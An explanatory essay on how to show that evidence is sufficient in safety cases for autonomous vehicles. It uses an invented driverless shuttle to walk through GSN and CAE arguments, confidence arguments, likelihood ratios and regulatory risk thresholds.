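# Showing that evidence is sufficient in safety cases for autonomous systems

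## Safety cases and the evidence they cite

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI models, dates the practice's formal introduction in Britain to 1965. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the railway, aviation, defence, medical, oil and gas, and car industries also use safety cases. Self-driving vehicles have their own standard, UL 4600. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision.

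The company that develops the system normally writes the case. Its own engineers read it, as do independent assessors, regulators and insurers. The case informs the decision on whether the system may go into service, or stay there after a change. In California, for example, a manufacturer that wants to deploy self-driving cars on public roads must apply to the Department of Motor Vehicles. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what the application must contain, including at least 50,000 autonomous test miles for most light vehicles, a description of the safety case and a description of the evidence behind it. The case must address functional safety (what happens when a component fails), the safety of the intended function (what happens when every component works but the design is poorly suited to the situation), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety.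 The department may consult outside experts and ask for more information before it decides. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules also built its June 2026 regulation around a safety case, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues found that the research consists mostly of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of individual projects, with very little systematic measurement, though they add that the same is true of most other safety activities. They also treat confirmation bias as a credible objection, because engineers who set out to argue that their system is safe may mainly notice the evidence that agrees with them. A list of favourable results is therefore not much use to a regulator unless the writer also explains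 why those results are enough, in a form that a sceptical reader can check.

### The basic terms, with an invented shuttle

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to make the vocabulary and reasoning easier to follow. A driverless shuttle running software release 4.2 carries passengers around a town centre at up to 30 km/h, by day and by night, in dry and wet weather, but not in snow.

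A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system that the safety case sets out to support. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives examples as broad as "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation" and as narrow as "Unit testing is complete". The claim for the shuttle is that it fails to give way safely in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians at unsignalled crossings, at 95% confidence. The confidence figure sets how demanding the evidence must be. A shuttle that fails in more than 1 in 1,000 encounters should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

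An argument is the series of claims that links the evidence to the overall claim. Each cited item of evidence is a record, such as a test report, a validation study or an analysis. For its claim about crossings, the shuttle's developer cites only one record, a report of 1,200 simulated encounters without a failure.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate, such as roads, speeds, weather and light. For the shuttle these are the town centre, the 30 km/h limit, day and night, dry and wet. How finely to describe them is a matter of judgement. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a method from the University of York, happen to use a shuttle bus among pedestrians to make the point. A description that lists only "people" may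 miss differences between children and adults that affect safety, so they would list the two separately. Too much detail causes trouble as well, because the number of combinations soon outgrows any analysis. (Their own term for the ODD is "operational domain model", since their method also covers robots and medical devices.)

The configuration is the exact combination of hardware, software, trained models, maps, settings and operating procedures that a record or claim is about. "Release 4.2" identifies only the software, so two shuttles running that release with different cameras have different configurations.

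Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all safety measures. Even if the claim about the shuttle is true, up to one encounter in a thousand may still go wrong, and other hazards remain, such as a passenger falling when the shuttle brakes hard. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, complain that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic views of risk, and that teams within one company often disagree about the risk.

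### Two ways of drawing the argument

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation's shapes. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, holds a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how lower claims support a higher one. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to a record. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications.

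In a small fragment for the shuttle, the top rectangle would hold the claim about crossings, and a context shape beside it would hold the ODD. A strategy below the claim, "argue from simulated encounters", leads to two further goals. The first is that the shuttle gave way safely in all 1,200 simulated encounters, and a circle beneath it refers to the simulation report. The second is that results from the simulator hold at the town's real crossings. Nothing supports the second goal yet, so the author puts a small hollow diamond under it, the GSN mark for an undeveloped line of argument.

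The other common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard. The same fragment carries over almost directly, with the goals becoming claims, the strategy an argument and the report evidence. NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments* describes two small differences. The author may write scope and explanations into the claim itself, where the shuttle's ODD could go, and may omit the argument element when the reasoning is obvious, although including it is often good practice.

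In GSN, an arrow from a goal to a record formally means that the author asserts the record is sufficient to establish the goal. This is a strong claim, and the standard cautions that using the notation does not make the argument true. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN offers little guidance on how to judge whether evidence is good enough, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that a poorly applied diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour. Readers also find it harder to spot what is missing than to check what is there. The diamond in the shuttle fragment marks one gap, but no symbol marks a goal that the author never thought to write, such as one stating that the simulated encounters included enough rain and darkness.

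### What tests, validation studies and analyses can show

A test record shows what the system did when engineers gave it chosen inputs. For Hawkins and colleagues, the main strength of testing is that engineers can do it on the real system in its real surroundings, which makes it fairly easy to show that the results are relevant. If engineers test on a closed track, they must also show that the track resembles the street. The main weakness is that no one can test everything, so the developer has to justify the choice of test cases.

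Simulation is also a form of testing, in which a model replaces some or all of the real world. The shuttle's developer can use it to test hundreds of times how the shuttle responds to a child stepping out from behind a parked van, which nobody could do on a street. Simulation can also begin before the vehicle is finished. But the developer must show that the model represents the real world well enough. Engineers sometimes make the simulation more realistic by connecting real components to it, an approach they call "in-the-loop".

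A validation record shows whether something the argument relies on, such as the simulator, the description of the ODD or the list of situations to test, is fit for that purpose. Hawkins and colleagues suggest, for instance, checking the list against field data from systems already in operation, to see whether it includes every situation those systems encountered. For the shuttle, a validation study might compare simulated stopping distances on wet paving with measured ones. A good match would make the 1,200 results more believable, but it would not show how often the shuttle fails to give way.

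An analysis record reports reasoning about a description of the system. In one kind from the York guidance, the analyst takes each decision the system has to make, lists what may actually be present, what the system may perceive and what it may do, and records the outcome of each combination. For the shuttle, one row would describe a pedestrian on the crossing whom the shuttle has not detected, so it continues at the same speed and hits them. Such a table identifies dangerous combinations that no test has yet produced, but it does not show how often they occur.

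Formal verification, or mathematical proof about a model of the system, is a stronger kind of analysis. A proof covers every state of the model, so it does not depend on a choice of test cases. The difficulty is making the model match the real vehicle and street, and making the formal property capture what the safety requirement meant. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with proofs for autonomous systems and recommend combining them with tests.

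The UK Ministry of Defence ranks the arguments that link evidence to a claim. Its "general order of merit" puts deterministic arguments such as proofs first, then statistical ones, then independent review, then indirect ones such as staff competence. This seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can mislead for a vehicle on a street, where a proof about a crude model of pedestrians may deserve less weight than a modest number of well-chosen track tests.

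### How the York guidance lays out a case

Hawkins and colleagues' top-level claim is that the autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. What counts as "sufficiently safe" depends on law, ethics and how people perceive the risk, so they require someone else to supply the definition.

The argument then splits into two branches, one for operation inside the defined operating context and one for operation outside it. The shuttle does not run in snow, but snow can start to fall halfway along a route. The case must therefore show that the shuttle recognises the boundary of its ODD, crosses it safely and, once outside it, follows a strategy that keeps the risk as low as possible.

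Within the operating context, the developer first identifies hazardous scenarios, each combining what the system is doing, the state of the surroundings and a decision. In one scenario for the shuttle, it is approaching an unsignalled crossing as a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and it decides to keep its speed. The developer then writes a "safe operating concept", which consists mainly of requirements for how the whole vehicle must behave to prevent harm in such scenarios. Those requirements pass down through the design, from the vehicle to its subsystems and then to their components. At every level, the case must show that the design meets each requirement, either with evidence at that level or by breaking the requirement down further, and that the design has not introduced dangerous failures. Black squares on the diagrams, called assurance claim points, mark where the author must give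 a separate argument for confidence.

The shuttle's simulation report would enter at the last of the eight stages, verification, which the York group revised in July 2026. When a requirement relies on testing, the author has to support four statements:

- The system passed the test cases.
- The test cases are sufficient to demonstrate the requirement within the operating context.
- The test platform is representative enough of the real system.
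- The testers worked in a trustworthy way.

A report of 1,200 encounters without a failure supports the first. The author needs further reasons, and probably further records, for the other three.

### Why "enough" is hard to settle for autonomous systems

Conventional systems usually have a human operator who can deal with events that the designers did not foresee. A driverless shuttle has to handle them by itself, on a street where, as Hawkins and colleagues accept, nobody can list every situation in advance. Some situations inside the ODD are therefore missing from the list, and running more tests from that list will not find them.

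Learned components add a different problem. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) identifies the probabilistic behaviour of machine-learning algorithms as a source of safety challenges. Engineers train a pedestrian detector on examples instead of writing its rules, so they cannot read the code to see which pedestrians it will miss. If the detector succeeds in one scene, that is only limited evidence that it will succeed in a similar scene where the pedestrian wears a different coat or the sun is lower. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) argue that the open setting and the use of AI together produce complexity that makes the assurance process itself uncertain.

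An autonomous system also changes over time, and Wagner and Carlan warn that a safety case that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety. They want developers to review the case after every safety-relevant change. When a manufacturer amends the operating terms of its permit, California requires an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, 25,000 autonomous test miles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require a permit modification, from the level of automation to the days of operation. A developer may well retrain a detector more often than it applies for a permit, and with each release it has to ask whether the old records still count as evidence.

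Finally, the harms that matter most, deaths and serious injuries, are rare, so a developer has almost no data on them until its fleet has driven a great deal. Wagner and Carlan propose an approach called "positive trust balance", in which the developer uses validation, rigorous engineering, a sound safety culture and monitoring after launch to support an expectation of low risk. The approach doesn't demand conclusive proof from the outset, which reflects the limits of what anyone can know at launch, but the reader of the case must still decide how far an expectation can stand in for a measurement. The shuttle's claim avoids part of this difficulty because it is based on a count of failures to give way, which should be more common than injuries and so easier to measure.

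The record still needs scrutiny. The developer has run 1,200 simulated encounters without a failure, against a limit of 1 failure in 1,000. The reader does not yet know whether 1,200 encounters are enough to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, how many of them took place at night or in the rain, how closely the simulated pedestrians resemble the town's, or whether the software tested was release 4.2.

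## Why relevant evidence may still be insufficient

A record is relevant to a claim if its result should change how likely we think the claim is. The shuttle's report of 1,200 simulated encounters is relevant to the claim about crossings because failures would have made the claim harder to believe. To be sufficient, evidence must support the claim over its whole scope, which for the shuttle includes wet nights, and to the required confidence. Almost any competent test of a shuttle near pedestrians would be relevant, so a developer can cite hundreds of relevant records and still not have sufficient evidence.

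### The step from record to claim

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished two questions that a sceptic can ask about any claim: "What have you got to go on?" and "How do you get there?" In one example, a prosecutor claims that a driver has broken the Road Traffic Acts. The evidence is the testimony of two policemen who timed the driver at 45 mph in a built-up area. Someone may accept their testimony and still ask why driving at that speed was an offence. The prosecutor then needs a general rule that anyone proved to have driven at more than 30 mph in a built-up area has committed an offence. Toulmin calls such a rule a warrant, and he calls whatever gives it authority, here the text of the Acts, its backing.

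Toulmin points out that more facts do not answer the question "How do you get there?", because the sceptic can ask the same question about the new facts. If a regulator asks why simulated encounters are any guide to real crossings, the shuttle's developer can't answer by simulating another 1,200 encounters.

The shuttle's warrant would be roughly that if a shuttle gives way safely in 1,200 simulated encounters of this kind, we can conclude that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters at the town's crossings. This inference looks much less obvious written out than as an arrow on a diagram. The warrant's backing would have to include a statistical calculation of the rate from the count, and a validation study of the simulator. Toulmin's scheme also includes a qualifier, such as "probably", and exceptions that would cancel the conclusion. For the shuttle, the qualifier is the 95% confidence.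 Safety engineers call such reasons for doubt defeaters.

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* that the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation descends partly from Toulmin's work. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls this influence unfortunate. ("Assurance case" is the general term for such cases, whether they concern safety, security or something else.) Toulmin was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not share premises, and in Rushby's view his scheme gives up the great strength of logic, which is that one can check the reasoning separately from the facts. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002), a conference paper, argues that many who adopted the scheme have distorted the concept of a warrant, and that a somewhat revised concept should remain central to evaluating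 arguments. This dispute seems to matter little for a safety case, because Rushby also wants reviewers to examine the justification for every step, and an engineer can ask "How do you get there?" without taking a side on the nature of logic.

### Arguing for confidence separately

In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed writing the justification as a separate argument. (Hawkins later co-wrote the York guidance on autonomous systems.) They complained that people writing safety cases included anything that might bear on safety, often "just in case". The arguments grew long, and nobody noticed when necessary parts were missing. Their remedy, the assured safety argument, has two linked parts. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing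 the safety argument.

This rule would change the small GSN diagram for the shuttle. The goal that simulator results hold at the town's real crossings is about the simulator, not the shuttle, so it would move to the confidence argument.

Assurance claim points, the black squares on the York guidance's diagrams, mark the places where the two arguments meet. The author puts one wherever the safety argument takes something for granted:

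- that a set of lower claims is enough to establish a higher one;
- that a piece of context, such as a list of hazards, is the right one to use;
- that a record is enough to establish the claim above it.

For each record, the author has to argue that it is both trustworthy and appropriate. The simulation report is trustworthy if, for instance, the testers followed the procedure and nobody corrupted the results. It is appropriate if this kind of simulation can support a claim about real crossings. Hawkins and colleagues observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and they ask for both arguments explicitly so that authors don't neglect appropriateness. This seems sensible, since an author could describe signed test logs at length without addressing whether the test suited the claim.

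No confidence argument can remove all doubt. The 2011 paper uses the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. In its method, the writer of a safety case identifies these gaps and justifies leaving them open, either by arguing that serious counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or by arguing that the rest of the case does not depend much on the point. The paper's worked example is an insulin pump. One gap is that patients might have altered their pumps, which would then no longer match the design documents. The justification for leaving this gap open is that nobody has reported such tampering and the pump's own checks would probably reveal it.

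Suppose nobody has compared the shuttle's simulated pedestrians with the town's real ones. Neither defence would work well here, because real pedestrians may easily behave differently and the claim about crossings depends entirely on this one record. Hawkins and colleagues list four things a developer can do about a gap: change the design, restrict the operation, bring an independent source of evidence into the safety argument, or strengthen the evidence for confidence. The shuttle's developer might film the town's crossings and compare the footage with the simulation. Hawkins and colleagues accept that this work could go on forever, so they ask for effort in proportion to the risk each gap poses.

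The third version of the GSN standard, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club published in 2021, added assurance claim points, drawn as squares, as an extension to the notation. A square on the arrow between a goal and a record marks a separate argument for using the record to support that goal, and a square on the record marks an argument for the record itself. If several records support one goal, a single square can cover all of their arrows. Every square needs a confidence argument, which can be as short as a paragraph of accompanying text.

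The standard also warns reviewers against challenging a valid record when the fault lies in how the author uses it. For example, the shuttle's simulation report could be accurate in every detail and still fail to support the claim about real crossings.

The squares show where reasons belong, but not how to tell good reasons from bad ones. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence* (Graydon, 2014) notes that the 2011 paper has no testable definition of "appropriate" or "trustworthy" for the context elements of an argument. The examples make the intention fairly clear, but two reviewers could still disagree about whether an author has met it.

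### What the test measured and what it means

Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for building assurance cases, comes closer to describing a good reason for moving from evidence to a claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides this move into two steps. The case's author first states a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is, and then infers a claim about "something useful", which describes what the evidence means. The second step usually relies on an outside theory, such as an established account of what a type of software test can reveal, and the author has to justify using that theory for this system.

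For the shuttle, the measured claim is that release 4.2 completed 1,200 encounters without a failure in a named simulator, with a named set of scenarios. The useful claim, the one in the safety case, is about a rate at real crossings rather than a count in a simulator.

Their main illustration comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, so it counted the bullet holes in planes that returned from combat. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The count covered only planes that had survived, so the Air Force had measured where a plane could take damage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. The counts were relevant and accurate, but a careless inference from damage to survival would have led the Air Force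 to armour the fuselage, which was the wrong decision.

Research on machine learning has a similar gap. Bloomfield and colleagues used an assurance case for an experimental autonomous vehicle to look for weaknesses in the available evidence. One technique they examined is a proof that small changes to a particular image do not alter an image classifier's answer. Such a proof covers only a small region around that image, so it does not show that the classifier can cope with whatever its camera sees. They found that the regions researchers use are arbitrary, that nobody can list all the future images around which the answer ought to be stable, and that the usual mathematical measure of a "small" change matches human vision poorly. An attacker can also cover a stop sign instead of making small changes to the image. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that such proofs do not provide much confidence.

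### How much a pass should change our minds

Suppose that a reader accepts the measured claim and can see how it bears on the useful one. The reader still has to decide how strongly it does so. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby caution against looking only at how confident people are once they have seen the evidence. They may have been confident already, in which case the evidence has done little. A better test is whether the evidence distinguishes the claim from its negation. For this they use a measure that the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes during the war. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The quotient of these probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Good's measure is its logarithm. By Bayes' rule,

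odds on the claim after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if the claim is false).

If a system passes a test 99% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.60 = 1.65. A reader who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends at odds of 1.65 to 1, which is a belief of only 62%. If engineers redesign the test so that the system passes only 5% of the time when the claim is false, but still 99% of the time when it is true, the ratio rises to 19.8 and the belief to 95%. All of the improvement comes from the lower pass rate when the claim is false.

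| Pass rate if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass, starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.65 | 29% | 62% | 94% |
| 5% | 19.8 | 83% | 95% | 99% |

The top right-hand figure illustrates the warning about prior confidence. A reader who was 90% sure before the weak test is 94% sure after it, almost as sure as someone who started at 50% and saw the strong test. If the developer reports only the final figure, nobody can tell that the weak test contributed 4 percentage points.

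A false-pass rate of 5% is also the most that the shuttle's claim allows. The 95% confidence in the claim is a property of the test. How strongly a reader should believe the claim after a pass also depends on what they knew beforehand. The claim is then 95% likely to be true only for a reader who started at 50%, and the reader who started at 20% gets to 83%.

Six independent passes of the weak test would be slightly stronger evidence than one pass of the strong test, since 1.65⁶ is about 20. But if the developer reruns the same scripts in the same simulator, the shuttle will probably pass again whether or not the claim is true, so the repeats add almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would still be surprising, given the earlier results, if the claim were false. After a successful series of tests, that usually means a different kind of evidence, such as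 an analysis of the code.

Probabilities such as the 60% and the 5% are hard to obtain. They often come from expert judgement, and sceptics doubt that people can judge such probabilities well. Bloomfield and Rushby don't treat the numbers as a rigid criterion and would accept a written justification that considers how far the evidence separates the claim from its alternatives, or ratings on a scale from "very surprised" to "certain". An expert who moves from "neutral" (0.5) to "confident" (0.9) scores 0.26 on a related measure from Keynes, which they describe as rather lukewarm and a reason to probe further. The developer can also measure part of the false-pass rate directly by deliberately degrading the shuttle's pedestrian detector and running the same encounters to see whether the shuttle still passes, which would mean the test was too easy.

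### Ways in which a relevant record falls short

Most of the trouble with relevant records takes one of these forms:

- The test has too few trials. A shuttle that fails once in 100 encounters, ten times the limit, would still complete 100 encounters without a failure about 37% of the time.
- The conditions differ from those in the claim. If every simulated encounter takes place in dry daylight, the claim has no support at night or in the rain.
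- The configuration is different. A pass by release 4.1 is not a pass by release 4.2.
- The test measures a proxy. The detector's score on a set of photographs is not a count of failures to give way.
- The test is undemanding. If every simulated pedestrian stands in plain view and crosses slowly, a shuttle with poor detection will pass too.

Each of these makes a pass more likely even though the claim is false, but more testing fixes only the first. A shuttle that gives way reliably by day but badly at night would pass a daytime test almost as often as one that gives way reliably at both times, so the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1, whether the test has 1,200 encounters or a million. When a developer answers every doubt with more trials, it helps to ask which doubts those trials could settle.

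Evidence of the right kind can also be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues mention testers who depart from the procedure, results corrupted between collection and analysis, and a faulty "test oracle", the rule that decides whether a run passes. If the shuttle's simulator recorded a failure only when the shuttle touched a pedestrian, it would count a near miss as giving way safely, and the 1,200 clean encounters would be much weaker evidence than they appear.

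### Whether separate confidence arguments are worth the trouble

An engineer might reasonably object that writing a confidence argument for every record doubles the paperwork, and that the second document will soon fill up with stock phrases. The insulin pump example partly supports this objection. One branch of its confidence argument covers the possibility that a commercial word processor corrupted the design document, and part of the answer is that nobody has reported such faults, which could be pasted into any safety case.

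Rushby's more fundamental objection is that if a set of lower claims only suggests a higher one, the argument must be missing a premise that would close the gap. If the engineers know the premise, they should put it in the main argument. If they don't, they cannot estimate how much doubt its absence leaves, and no one can say how many confidence claims would be enough. Rushby thinks assurance claim points make an argument easier to read but don't help anyone assess it. The alternative is to state the main argument so fully that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the higher one. The shuttle's goal about the simulator would then stay in the main diagram, whereas the 2011 paper would have removed it.

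Separating the confidence argument from the safety argument is supposed to reduce paperwork. Everything in the confidence argument must attach to a particular step in the safety argument, so the author can no longer add a general assurance of quality just in case. Hawkins and colleagues report that in their preliminary experience the core safety argument became clearer and smaller. They have no measurements, though, and a smaller core argument does not necessarily make the whole case smaller. They also accept that it may not be possible to defend every step in a large case, and suggest starting with the steps that matter most for reducing risk.

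Rushby's complaint is much stronger where one claim supports another than where a record supports a claim. In the first case, it is probably better to state the missing premise whenever the engineers can identify it. In the second, Rushby agrees that evidence can never guarantee a claim about the world and that someone has to weigh it, and Assurance 2.0 requires a written justification at this step. So a developer who rejects separate confidence arguments still has to explain why 1,200 simulated encounters are enough.

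Boilerplate is still a risk with either method. A simple check is whether the justification would have to change if the record were replaced with a different one. "The tests were conducted by competent staff using approved tools" would fit almost any test report. A more specific justification, such as "The simulated pedestrians step out at the speeds we filmed at the town's crossings", would have to change, and a reviewer can verify it.

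## Wording the claim and setting its acceptance threshold

We can judge whether evidence is sufficient for a claim only if the claim is worded precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false. "The shuttle handles pedestrians safely" is too vague, because two people could watch the same 1,200 encounters and disagree about whether it was true, and watching more encounters would not settle the matter. The shuttle's developer can replace this sentence with a seven-part claim.

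| Part of the claim | Wording for the shuttle | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | Release 4.2 with the listed cameras, maps, settings and operating procedures | The developer cites tests of a shuttle with better cameras |
| ODD | The town centre at up to 30 km/h, day and night, dry and wet, no snow | Tests in dry daylight seem to cover a wet night |
| Event counted | One approach to an unsignalled crossing with at least one pedestrian on it or waiting at the kerb | Easy encounters dilute the failures |
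| Definition of failure | The shuttle touches a pedestrian, passes within 1 metre of one, or makes one stop or step back | A near miss counts as a success |
| Rate | At most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters | "Rarely" means whatever the reader likes |
| Confidence | 95% | A short, lucky test counts as proof |
| Period | The first 12 months of service, or until the configuration changes | Nobody knows when the claim expires |

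The definition of the counted event is easy to overlook, but it sets the denominator of the failure rate. Suppose the service has 2,000 encounters a day and fails in two of them, a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the pedestrian had already stepped onto the crossing in only 400 of those encounters, and both failures were among them, counting only those 400 gives a rate of 1 in 200. Either count is defensible, but a developer who can choose between them afterwards can report a failure rate five times lower without changing the shuttle. The wording also has to settle smaller matters, such as whether a class of thirty schoolchildren counts as one encounter, as it does here, or thirty.

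A rate also depends on the mix of conditions it averages over. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how the robotaxi company Waymo approves new releases. They point out that two cities within the same ODD can get different amounts of rain, and so differ in risk. Waymo therefore ties each approval to a configuration, an ODD, a set of locations and a size of deployment. The shuttle's limit of 1 in 1,000 is an average over this town's mix of day and night, dry and wet, so it would not apply to a rainier town.

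Standards for automated driving use two terms where this example has one threshold. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, an earlier Waymo paper (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), quotes both definitions. An "acceptance criterion" represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a "validation target" is a value used to argue that the system meets the criterion. For the shuttle, the criterion might be that it is no more dangerous to pedestrians than a competent and careful driver, and the target would be 1 in 1,000. The acceptance threshold is the target plus the required confidence, so here it is 1 in 1,000 at 95%. Someone still has to argue that a shuttle which meets the target also meets the criterion, and this step is easy to skip because the target looks precise.

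### Where thresholds come from

The crash rate of human drivers is probably the most familiar source for the threshold. Waymo predicts how many collisions its vehicles will have per million miles, at each level of severity, and compares the prediction with a human benchmark. This comparison measures harm directly, and the public can understand it, but the benchmark must be adjusted to make it fair. A national average includes motorway driving, which involves no pedestrian crossings, so it is a poor guide to the risk in a town centre. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a town might reasonably ask for a lower crash rate than that average.

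A model of a good driver avoids this last problem. The UN's regulation on automated driving requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures for showing this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the companion UN text, a template for national rules, sets no single performance metric. (The regulation is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.)

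The benchmark is older than this regulation. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets exact following distances, such as 10.8 metres at 30 km/h. For conditions that its formulas do not specify, it uses what a competent and careful human driver could do as the standard, according to the text on the legal database Lexploria.

The developer has to decide how the competent and careful driver behaves to get a threshold from this phrase. Suppose the model driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the car travels 8.3 metres before braking begins and another 5.8 metres before it stops, a total of about 14 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the driver stops in time, so the shuttle must too. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the driver has less than 2 metres to brake and hits them at about 25 km/h.

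The developer can apply this model to any scenario before the shuttle carries passengers, which is an advantage over crash statistics. But the results depend heavily on the assumed reaction time, and the model can set too low a standard for a machine. A shuttle that starts braking after 0.3 seconds could stop in just over 8 metres, yet it would still meet the benchmark if it hit the pedestrian 10 metres ahead, because the model driver hits the pedestrian too. The model driver in this example also only reacts, whereas a careful human might have slowed down on seeing a parked van beside the crossing.

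Nobody has settled which model to use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the UN guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. They may compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine approaches, and the guidance would not presume that any of these is better than the others. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two manufacturers could set different thresholds for the same crossing. A reviewer therefore has to examine the choice of benchmark as well as the test result.

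A fixed risk figure gives the manufacturer less discretion in setting the threshold. A footnote in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives a figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The European Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The figure is a suggestion rather than a legal maximum. The footnote calls it "indicative" and says it "could be considered" when a manufacturer brings a system to market. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

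The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated valet parking. It did not change the annex that contains the footnote. The parking rules are stricter and require a parking system to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and failing tests, whereas under the 2022 text the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for the system as a whole.

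A figure such as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is the same for every manufacturer and doesn't change when the results come in. But it covers all causes of death together, so the shuttle's developer can't tell from it how much of the risk may arise at crossings. It also allows a shuttle that averages 15 km/h four times as many deaths per kilometre as a coach that averages 60 km/h, because in 10 million hours the shuttle covers 150 million kilometres and the coach covers 600 million.

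The developer could also compare the shuttle with an existing system. French railways have a rule, "globalement au moins aussi bon", that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. For the shuttle, the obvious comparison is the ordinary bus on the same route, which meets the same pedestrians at the same crossings. But a single bus route produces few accidents to compare with, and if the bus has a poor safety record, the standard for the shuttle will be low. A developer might instead compare release 4.2 with release 4.1. This can show that something has got worse, but not that either release is safe enough.

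The last source is the principle in British safety law of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test is whether the developer could still do more at a reasonable cost, so it doesn't give a numerical threshold. If a second camera costing a few thousand pounds would halve the failures at night, the developer should fit it even if the shuttle already meets a threshold of 1 in 1,000. However, a system may still be too dangerous after every reasonable precaution, especially if the technology is new. The principle therefore needs an upper limit on risk from one of the other sources, and works best as an additional duty once the system is below that limit.

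These sources overlap, so a developer who cites several may be citing much the same human driving record more than once. The European Commission derived its fixed figure from accident data, most of which almost certainly comes from human driving. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. It also requires manufacturers to take account of any available accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

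### Tying the shuttle's threshold to harm

At 2,000 encounters a day, the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 allows two failures a day, or 730 a year. Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens to the pedestrian. If nearly all the failures only make someone pause while the shuttle passes, they are a nuisance and may make the shuttle unpopular. But if even one failure a month ends with someone being run over, the service should not be running.

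The developer can check the limit against the EU figure with a short calculation:

deaths per hour = encounters per hour × failures per encounter × deaths per failure.

Suppose the town's shuttles together run for 100 hours a day, so they have 20 encounters per hour of operation. With 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, they have 0.02 failures per hour. To stay within 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, at most 1 failure in 200,000 may be fatal. Even that rate is low enough only if no passenger ever dies in a fall and no cyclist dies in a collision, because deaths at crossings would use the whole allowance.

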